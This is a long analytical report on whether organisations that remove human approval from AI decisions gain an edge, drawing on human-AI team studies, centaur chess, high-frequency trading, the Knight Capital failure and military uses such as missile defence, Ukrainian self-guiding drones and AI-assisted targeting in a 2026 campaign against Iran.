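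Stubbornness seems to explain the failure in those four settings better than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. In their own counts, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, but those who were wrong when the AI was right also kept theirs 59% to 84% of the time. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may have made it harder to give up.

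Reviewers who stubbornly overrule a better AI have the opposite problem to approval fatigue. This is worse for a rival that keeps humans in the loop, because it makes the rival's decisions less accurate as well as slower.

Overriding the AI well also gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. If the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 160 errors and introduces 16. If it is right in 990, only 10 errors remain, so the same reviewer fixes 8 and introduces about 20. At these rates, review lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 97.6% of the time.

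Keeping this reviewer may still make sense, because accuracy counts all errors equally. If the eight errors would have killed patients and the twenty only led to a second scan, most hospitals would accept the twenty to prevent the eight.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, derive a different kind of threshold, based on how people weigh evidence. In their model, a person and an AI each have evidence about an unknown quantity, and some of it is the same. For example, a doctor and an AI may both have seen a patient's blood test. A doctor who reasoned ideally would count the test only once, and would always do better with the AI's advice than either the doctor or the AI could alone, however good the AI became.

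Real people often take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, and so count the test twice. Amin and colleagues work out what this habit costs. They measure the quality of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of general background knowledge, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. Let λ be the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and let T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A. The average squared error is then:

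person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

With no overlap, the second term in the first line vanishes and the person with AI always does better than the AI alone, because T is larger than τ₀ + τ_A. With overlap, the AI does better alone once it is precise enough. Suppose the person's evidence is as precise as the background knowledge. If the overlap is 20%, the AI must be about 3.1 times as precise as the person to do better alone. The threshold falls to about 1.5 times at an overlap of 45%, and to 1.1 times at 67%. Above 75%, the AI does better alone as soon as it is more precise than the person.

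The threshold exists only because people misuse the advice. Training could raise it, and so could a display that separates new information from what the doctor already knows. The model also implies that people stay useful longest where they know things the AI doesn't, such as how a patient looked at the bedside. If cameras and sensors give the AI that evidence too, the overlap rises and the threshold falls.

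Amin and colleagues also show how much an independent second opinion can help. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. A defector that removes the doctor loses this check. It could add a second AI instead, but that works only if the two models make different mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that even models from different families may make similar ones.

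### The rise and fall of human-computer chess

In chess, people went from being better than computers, to being useful partners for them, to being unnecessary. Garry Kasparov recounts in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he beat 32 chess computers at once in 1985, narrowly defeated IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. After the defeat, Kasparov took up the idea of playing with a computer as a partner, and organisers began to hold "freestyle" tournaments in which players could use any computer help they liked.

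In a passage quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov describes a 2005 tournament where strong players with weak laptops beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters because they were better at directing their machines to the positions that mattered. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* describes the winners, ZackS, as the only mainly computer-based opponent that the grandmasters had failed to eliminate.

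The advantage of such teams was less clear than this well-known story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by computers alone. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but they did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of how bad their errors were.

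The person on a human-computer chess team usually added little chess judgement and mainly decided which program to trust when several disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). For years, the programs were so strong that choosing between them was no longer useful. It became useful again when very different kinds of strong program appeared, but by then another program did the choosing.

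People seem to have stayed useful longest in chess games that gave them the most time to think. In February 2016, someone signing as Tim wrote on a New York University site that humans still had something to add in correspondence chess, where players can spend far longer on each move. So after Deep Blue's victory, people stayed useful for about a decade in ordinary games and perhaps for nearly two decades in correspondence games.

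Other fields may not allow that long. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that where AI has caught up with human experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or passing it in only one or two years. In chess, getting from Kasparov's 32 wins to Deep Blue's victory took twelve years. On the other hand, it is unusually hard for a person to stay useful in chess, because the computer can see all the evidence on the board and the rules define what counts as winning. A manager may know something about a client that isn't in any file, and may need to decide what the firm should try to achieve.

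### Have the experiments given people a fair chance?

The evidence that people worsen the result when the AI is better at the task is limited, despite the number of papers. Fewer than 9% of the effect sizes in the 2026 analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. They also leave out tasks that neither the person nor the AI can do alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* objects that the 2024 analysis drew mostly on simple classifiers that predate today's leading models. The 2026 analysis largely resolves this objection because it covers only generative AI and still finds a loss, but peer review takes time, so many of its models are out of date. Newer models are usually stronger, so the loss would be larger if the 2024 pattern holds.

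*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for teams of people and AI. This doesn't necessarily mean that people improve on the AI's results, because a team can do better than a clinician alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The studies also defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients.

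A more serious objection is that most participants never find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had given participants the correct answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, whereas a practicing radiologist has years to learn which of the system's readings to distrust.

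When participants got feedback, humans and AI together scored slightly higher than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), but they scored lower without it (g = −0.17). The gap was wider in experiments where the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Both positive figures are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback.

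Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that recorded each decision. Participants who had useful signals to learn from came to side with the AI more often where it performed better than they did. This would bring a rival's accuracy closer to the defector's, but someone who has learned only to defer can't take it any higher than that. People need prompt, clear feedback to learn this. A doctor may learn within days whether a scan showed a fracture, but a board may wait years to learn whether a merger was wise, and may never know what would have happened without it.

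Dividing the work avoids much of the problem. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so both did the whole task and the person had to judge which answer was better. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, who co-wrote both analyses, recommends assigning each part of the task to whichever does it better. Michelle Vaccaro adds that people do best at parts that need an understanding of context or emotion, and AI at repetitive or data-heavy work.

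A rival that follows this advice stops having people check the AI's share of the work, so it handles that share just as the defector does. The two differ only on the parts the rival gives to people. If people are better at those parts, the defector does them faster but worse. The rival would have to keep testing the AI alone on those parts, because a division that suited last year's model may leave people doing work that the new one does better.

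## What does speed win in financial markets?

Trading is the oldest large-scale test of taking people out of the loop. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions, but computers now do, and on the fastest markets nobody approves individual orders. People write the programs, decide how much money to risk and watch the results.

### A race for one stale quote

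Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, A and B. On B, a market maker (a firm that makes money by standing ready to buy and sell) offers 200 shares at £10.00. A large buyer on A then pushes the price there up to £10.01. The offer on B is now stale, because it is a penny too cheap. Latency arbitrage is profiting from a stale offer before its owner can withdraw it.

Every firm that watches both exchanges sees the new price at almost the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and several rivals send orders to buy at £10.00. Exchange B handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so only the first succeeds. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival buys the shares for £2 less than they are worth, at the market maker's expense. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody gains.

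Everyone can see that the offer is too cheap, so human approval would only add delay. People take about a fifth of a second to react to even a simple signal.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured how quick these races are and what they are worth. Ordinary market data leave out failed messages, so they don't show who lost a race. Britain's financial regulator, where two of the three worked, used its legal powers to get the complete message records from the London Stock Exchange. The records cover the 350 largest listed British companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015, and contain about 2.2 billion messages. The team counted a race whenever two or more participants tried to act on the same offer at nearly the same time, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing.

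The winner of a race most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A human reaction takes at least 20,000 times as long. The average margin was 79 microseconds, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021). Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute, and races made up 22% of trading in those shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money within a second in about a fifth of them.

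Six firms won 82% of the races and had 87% of the losses, so they were mostly racing one another. Removing people from trading allowed these firms to compete but didn't determine which of them won. Once several firms trade without people, they have to compete on other things, such as microwave links, faster chips and computers placed next to the exchange's own. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to pay for speed to protect itself, although the spending leaves all of them worse off.

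### How much of the money is in the races

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage in shares was worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. They extrapolated the figure from London data, and it could range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race. They estimate $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy. These estimates exclude races in futures, bonds, currencies and options.

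These data are now eleven years old, but later work still depends on them. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange CME, uses the London results to interpret orders that arrive within microseconds of each other, because CME's public data also lack the failed attempts. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) uses newer American data and finds an average of 68 opportunities for latency arbitrage per share per day in 120 shares from 2010 to 2023. It infers these opportunities from price movements, so it cannot show how many of them firms raced to take.

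The leading automated trading firms earn far more than the estimated $5 billion prize from races for shares. Sen (2026) reported for Reuters that in 2025 Jane Street took in $39.6 billion in trading revenue, Hudson River Trading $12.3 billion and Citadel Securities $12.2 billion. If these three had won every race for shares in the world, the prize would have been about 8% of their combined revenue. The true share could be higher, since the race estimate is old and leaves out most kinds of asset, but even the highest estimate for 2020, $11.4 billion, is only 18% of that revenue. Citadel Securities' revenue has since grown, to more than $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026).

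Speed is worth more to these firms than the profits from winning races, because a market maker also needs it to avoid losing money on its own offers. Of the offers taken in races in the London data, firms outside the top six made 58% but took only 20%. Aquilina and colleagues show that, in theory, a slow firm can still make offers but only breaks even at prices that earn a fast firm a profit. A firm that waited for human approval could therefore hardly profit as a market maker on a fast exchange.

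Much of the rest of the money doesn't depend on microsecond speed. Jane Street also holds some positions for weeks or months, and part of its 2025 profit came from stakes in private companies such as Anthropic. JPMorgan Chase, a bank with no special reputation for speed, made $35.8 billion from trading that year, almost as much as Jane Street.

### Bets that last weeks or months

The slower bets can also lose a lot of money. In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, largely on AI-related investments, according to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026), which relays Reuters. One of those investments was in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares and had to sell most of them quickly. Citadel, the investment firm of Citadel Securities' founder, bought them at a discount of about 10%, which helped lift its main fund's July return from about 0.45%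 to 5.9%. Citadel profited because it had cash when another fund was forced to sell, and an hour's delay for a person to approve the deal would hardly have mattered.

Over these periods, a defector would gain mainly if its decisions were better, and studies disagree about whether they would be.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an AI model to predict share prices. It beat 54.5% of the price targets analysts published between 2001 and 2018, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). Analysts did better on companies in financial distress or with valuable intangible assets, such as brands and patents, where it helps to know the business well. The AI did better where there was a lot of clear information to process.

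Cao and colleagues' model beat its AI-only version in every year when they added the analysts' forecasts to its data, according to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021). The combination also made fewer extreme errors. But the machine still made the final forecast and the analysts only supplied information, so this is not augmentation. A defector could do the same by buying published forecasts, as long as other firms kept paying analysts to write them.

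*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) reports a test at Spain's securities regulator that included human review of the AI's answers. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, four AI systems scored the 35 shares in Spain's main index. The paper calculates the return from buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest. When the systems were asked a simple question, these portfolios beat the index by 0.35 percentage points a month, which could easily be chance. Detailed instructions raised this to 2.24 points. When a person also reviewed the answers and had the AI correct its mistakes, it rose to 3.04 points.

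The last step is the relevant one here, and the evidence for it is weak. Monthly results typically varied by three to five points, so a difference of 0.8 over ten months could be luck. Across all 35 shares, the reviewed scores predicted the right direction 57.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the unreviewed ones. The review could also run past the first trading day of the month, when the portfolio was supposed to have already bought its shares. Many of the models' mistakes were basic, such as using the accounts of a German company with a similar name. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw fewer of them as the models improved, so a reviewer should have less to fix now.

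In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment*, Caner, Capponi and colleagues (2026) found that an AI portfolio did worse when they added human analysts' recommendations. AI agents chose shares from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and a statistical method decided how much of each to hold. The researchers measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return by how much it fluctuates. On data from October 2021 to April 2024, the ratio was 1.09 for the AI portfolio, 0.27 for the whole index, and 0.11 for the AI portfolio with the analysts' recommendations added.

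Caner and colleagues blame the analysts' emotions and biases, but the size of the drop is probably due as much to how the test worked. It mixed the analysts' recommendations into the selection instead of having someone review the AI's choices and overrule only the bad ones. The team also tried many ways of weighting the shares and reported the one that did best over the test period, which a real investor could not have identified in advance.

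Two other studies give some support to leaving people out. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate after the data service FactSet added generative AI to its product, while a machine's forecasts based on much the same information did not. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and AI models predicted how well new ventures would do. Averaging the best person's predictions with the best model's was no better than using the model's alone, but the person and the model never discussed a case.

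None of this evidence shows a large, dependable gain from removing people from slower investing. Keeping them doesn't seem to help much either, except when they have information the AI lacks.

### Changing the rules of the race

A lead of a few microseconds matters because exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time. An exchange could instead hold a batch auction, collecting all the orders that arrive in, say, a tenth of a second and matching them at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker's cancellation would count as long as it arrived before the auction, even if a rival's order had arrived first. If the cancellation came too late, the rivals would have to outbid one another for the shares, pushing the price up to about £10.01 and leaving almost no profit.

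If auctions were held every tenth of a second, being 10 microseconds faster would still help, but only when the price changed in the last 10 microseconds before an auction. That would be about one price change in 10,000.

Speed bumps are a smaller change, in which the exchange adds a short delay to some or all orders. If it delays purchases but lets cancellations through at once, market makers have time to withdraw stale offers. Several exchanges, including Cboe and the London Metal Exchange, proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, but regulators do not generally agree on them.

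Investors would benefit from ending the races, because market makers charge everyone a little more to cover their losses in them. In the London data, an investor paid market makers about £3 on a £10,000 trade, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this by 17%, or roughly 50p. They also point out that the firms that profit from the races have good reason to oppose ending them.

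Neither reform would bring people back into the loop. A tenth of a second is far too short for someone to approve an order. If approval took ten seconds and an exchange held auctions once an hour, the delay would matter for only one price change in 360. But investors would have to wait up to an hour to trade, and *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) treats the wait for everyone as the main drawback of batch auctions. An exchange can make this choice for all its traders because their orders have to pass through it.

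### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 a fault at Knight Capital, an American firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading, showed how much an error can cost at this speed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the fault to a software update. Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent out customers' orders, and a technician missed one of them. That server still had a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used a setting that had once switched this function on, so orders with the setting started it again on the missed server.

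When the market opened on 1 August, the server kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, leaving Knight with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, which brought it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). By comparison, Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate that one of the best-known races, between S&P 500 futures and the funds that track the same index, yields a total profit of about $75 million a year.

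Knight had people on the loop. Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the cause while trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started the old function on those as well. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

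Having a person approve each customer order would not have prevented the loss, because the 212 orders were genuine and the fault came later in the process. An automatic cut-off probably would have prevented it. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Like any rule set in advance, such a cut-off barely slows trading but covers only the failures that someone has foreseen. For unforeseen failures, staff need the means and authority to disconnect the system before they understand what is wrong. At Knight's average rate of loss, disconnecting it after one minute would have cost about $10 million.

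## In which military tasks does waiting for a human lose the fight?

Nobody can slow two opposing armies at once, as an exchange can with its traders, so if one side pauses for human approval, the other keeps going. Whether the pause loses the fight depends on how much time the task allows for a decision, which ranges from seconds to years. The last column below shows what a side that stopped waiting for approval would gain over an equally equipped rival that still waited.

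| Task | Time to decide | What else limits the result | Gain from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an incoming missile | Seconds | Interceptors in stock | Often the whole fight |
| Close air combat | Seconds | Fuel, weapons, the aircraft | Large, unless a person can approve the fight beforehand |
| A drone's last approach | Under a minute | The radio link | Large only where the link fails before anyone has picked a target |
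| Choosing targets | Minutes if they move, days if they don't | Intelligence, aircraft, bombs | Small for fixed targets |
| Production and supply | Months to years | Factories, money, parts | Small |
| Holding territory, deterrence | Months to years | Troops, what the enemy believes | Small |

### Seconds to stop a missile

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon, so one that skims the waves may be detected only about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, it arrives 83 seconds later, and at a little under three times the speed of sound it arrives in 25 seconds. If the ship's last defence is a gun that can hit the missile only within 1.5 kilometres, there are five seconds to fire at the slower missile and 1.5 to fire at the faster one. In that time a sailor would have to notice the alarm, judge whether the object was hostile and press a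 button, and then do the same for the next missile.

Navies accepted decades ago that a ship under missile attack can't wait for a human to approve each shot. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search, track and fire by itself once the crew switches on its automatic mode, and the Aegis system on larger warships has a similar mode for its missiles. The crew still decides, but in advance, by choosing when to turn the mode on and what counts as a threat.

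A navy that required a human to approve every shot would lose ships. But a navy that drops this rule gains no lead over those that already use automatic modes. So although this is the clearest case for removing people, almost no navy would gain an advantage by doing it.

These weapons were acceptable partly because their job was narrow. Few harmless objects at sea fly straight at a warship at the speed of sound. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons are old, and that what is new is using modern AI in many more settings than the earlier, more bounded systems. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger's case for human judgement, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor.

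Automated systems make mistakes even in air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen, after the system classified both aircraft as missiles.

### Dogfights, simulated and real

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, staged simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The program knew its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no real sensor provides, and it took head-on shots that pilots are not allowed to take in training. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, citing the work of the military analyst Paul Scharre, recounts that AI agents in such simulations also flew manoeuvres that a pilot's body could not withstand.

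DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the fights. Officials have not said who won.

These trials compare an AI with an unaided pilot, so they overstate what a defector would gain. A rival could put the same AI in its own jets and have a person, on the ground or in another aircraft, approve the fight before the two sides close in. The AI would do all the flying, with superhuman reactions and no pilot on board to protect. The defector would have an advantage over this rival only if the enemy appeared without warning or jammed the link to the person. Dogfights are also rare now, because pilots usually fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see.

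### When jamming cuts off the operator

The best evidence on links that fail comes from Ukraine. The main weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which an operator steers using live video from its camera. Small drones now cause about 80% of battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent.

Drone operators lose the video picture during the final approach because jammers near the target drown out the radio signal, and hills or trees block it as the drone descends. With a working signal, a human would be quick enough to steer, since a drone moving at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 16 seconds to cover the last 450 metres.

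*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes Ukraine's response to jamming, known as pixel-lock. While the drone is still outside the jammers' range, the operator selects a target in the video and hands control to a vision program on board. The program stores the patch of the image showing the target. In each later frame, it scores every patch for how likely it is to show the same object and steers towards the best match. Expensive weapons have used this method since the 1970s, and cheap chips now make it possible on disposable drones. According to RBC-Ukraine, one such module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres.

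The most widely quoted hit rates come from a March 2025 paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It gives a success rate of around 10 to 20% for drones that an operator steers all the way, and 70 to 80% for drones that guide themselves. Units that once sent eight or nine drones at a target could often manage with one or two self-guiding ones.

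These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, who have reason to speak well of the technology, and a strike within a "reasonable radius" counted as a success. The module's maker claimed a smaller gain of two to four times in Litnarovych's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they’re already winning*. Early versions also could not yet hit moving trucks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

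The technology has spread quickly since. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. According to Trench Art, self-guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026.

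Most of this gain doesn't require removing people from the decision to attack. The operator still finds the target and decides to attack it, and the program takes over only the steering. CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack in Ukrainian forces. A rival that keeps people in the loop can therefore achieve the 70 to 80% hit rate too.

The defector gains its extra advantage when the link fails before a person has chosen a target, which may happen deep behind enemy lines or over a heavily jammed front. Its drones can keep searching for a target, while the rival's have to turn back or attack a place chosen before launch. Russia seems to be moving in this direction. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia struck Kyiv with self-guiding drones on 2 December 2026, and some of its designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. It is unclear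 how well these designs can distinguish a fuel truck from a bus.

Links can also fail without jamming, so a force whose weapons need a remote operator depends on whoever runs the link. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, covered all Ukrainian-held territory and the areas along the front. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed, as Kryzhanivska noted in an earlier edition.

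### Keeping the operator on a cable

Both sides also have fibre-optic drones, which avoid jamming while keeping the human fully in control. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The video and the operator's commands travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the operator can call off the attack until the last moment.

The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly. A 50-kilometre spool that once cost $300 cost $2,500 in 2026, the Kyiv Independent reports. Many of Ukraine's drones cost less than $1,000, so a spool that long can cost more than twice as much as the drone. For an army that chose cables over self-guidance, the main drawbacks of keeping human control would be higher spending and shorter range. It could accept these drawbacks more easily for important targets than for every attack.

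### One pilot for each drone

Autonomy could also overcome a shortage of pilots. Ukraine used more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. If each flight took a pilot half an hour, flying them would take 100,000 hours a month, or the working time of about 600 people. Crews need far more people than that because they spend much of their time preparing drones, moving and hiding, and AI that only replaced the piloting would not remove that work. Self-guidance has also made pilots easier to find, since a soldier can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS.

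The shortage becomes severe when many drones must attack at once. A hundred drones arriving in the same minute need a hundred pilots and a hundred clear video channels. In a swarm, the drones would share what they detect, divide the targets among themselves and adjust when some are lost. A person could approve the attack as a whole but not follow each drone's choices. A rival could still set the area, the kinds of target and the time limit in advance, as a ship's captain does with missile defence.

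The advantage of a true swarm over one that follows a human's plan is still largely a forecast. In March 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms, and no true swarms. The Pentagon describes its own swarm project, Swarm Forge, as semi-autonomous.

### A thousand targets on the first day

Choosing targets was long a slow task in which analysts compared photographs, intercepted messages and maps. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the US military used an AI-based program, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them in the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The system included Anthropic's model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

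The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) reports that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", while the time to synchronise targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours. Amdahl's law would explain the difference between these speed-ups if the first figure describes a single step and the second something closer to the whole process.

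Even those hours may not have set the pace of the campaign. The 13,000 targets average about 170 a day over the 75 days between the first strikes and Stanley's statement, far fewer than the system suggested on the first day. Many of the best targets may have been gone by then, but the supply of aircraft, bombs and crews must also have limited the strikes.

The campaign is evidence for augmentation, because officials say that people approved the strikes. The Independent's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans make the final decisions. The military therefore gained speed without removing humans from the decisions. The benefit of removing them would have depended on how much time the approvals took and whether they did any good.

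### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

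Accounts of the cause have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be at fault, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former officers who said much the same. In September, Pentagon investigators listed heavy reliance on AI alongside the old images and faulty intelligence. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory information, according to American reports relayed by 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Staff cuts also contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

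The two accounts are consistent. People made the original error by leaving the old entry in place, and others then trusted a program to catch it, although the program had not been built for that.

Three days before those findings became public, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, took up the same problem in its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses from human rights groups, universities and think tanks warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported. Authenticating a target means checking that it is what the record claims, which takes much longer than approving it.

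Critics can point to Israel's Lavender system, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Just Security, operators often treated its recommendations as human decisions. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, puts Lavender's false-positive rate at 10 to 20%. Mackiewicz also lists errors that automation contributed to, but not all of them should count against AI. The list includes the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which Mackiewicz blames on wrong coordinates.

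Where human approval has become a formality, there is little difference between AI supporting the chain of decisions that leads to a strike and AI controlling it. Defenders of AI targeting usually answer that the machine only advises, and the retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the distinction between support and control is the critical one.

Proper checks would not have taken much time. If an analyst spent ten minutes comparing each of the first day's 1,000 targets with recent images, the work would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. If each check took an hour, the work would take 125 people. The US Army has spoken of going from 55 targets a day to 5,000 with better AI, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. Hour-long checks on 5,000 targets would take 625 people, compared with the more than 50,000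 who use Maven.

These people can work in parallel, like the insurance firm's reviewers, and a building will still be there an hour later. A rival can therefore keep real checks for fixed targets and lose almost nothing to a defector. But a missile launcher that drives off ten minutes after firing may be gone by the time the analyst finishes.

Dropping the checks could also make the strikes worse. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Air Force Times cites from a 2024 report. In bad conditions, such as poor weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are at least two years old, and today's models have probably narrowed or closed the gap. But better object recognition would not have prevented the strike on the school, because the school was easy to recognise as a building and the error was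 in a record of what the building was for.

### Factories, stocks and ground

Over months, an army's results depend on how much equipment it can send into battle. Ukraine made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, about 900 times as many. For 2026 it set aside about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones, or about €3,300 each. AI can help design drones and run the factories, but the factories still need deliveries of motors, batteries and explosives, whether a person or an AI orders them.

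Better guidance partly makes up for having fewer drones. At a hit rate of 15%, 200,000 drones score 30,000 hits. At 75%, 40,000 drones would do the same. As long as enough worthwhile targets are within reach, that saves 160,000 drones, which explains why a poorer country would strongly want self-guidance.

For forces that survive to fire again, such as tanks or gun crews, numbers count for more. In a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, each side destroys the other at a rate proportional to the number of shooters it has left. A side's fighting strength is then its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. A defector whose units fire ten times as fast could match a rival with about 3.2 times as many units (the square root of ten), but would lose to a rival with four times as many. The model assumes that every unit can find and aim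 at every enemy, which is seldom true in practice.

Air defence is the clearest case where missile stocks can matter more than decision speed, because an automatic system can make every decision perfectly and still run out of missiles. Russia sends large waves of cheap drones alongside its missiles mainly to exhaust Ukraine's defences, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Stanley called firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone "a losing equation". At $2 million a missile, the defender pays a hundred times as much as the attacker for each drone it stops.

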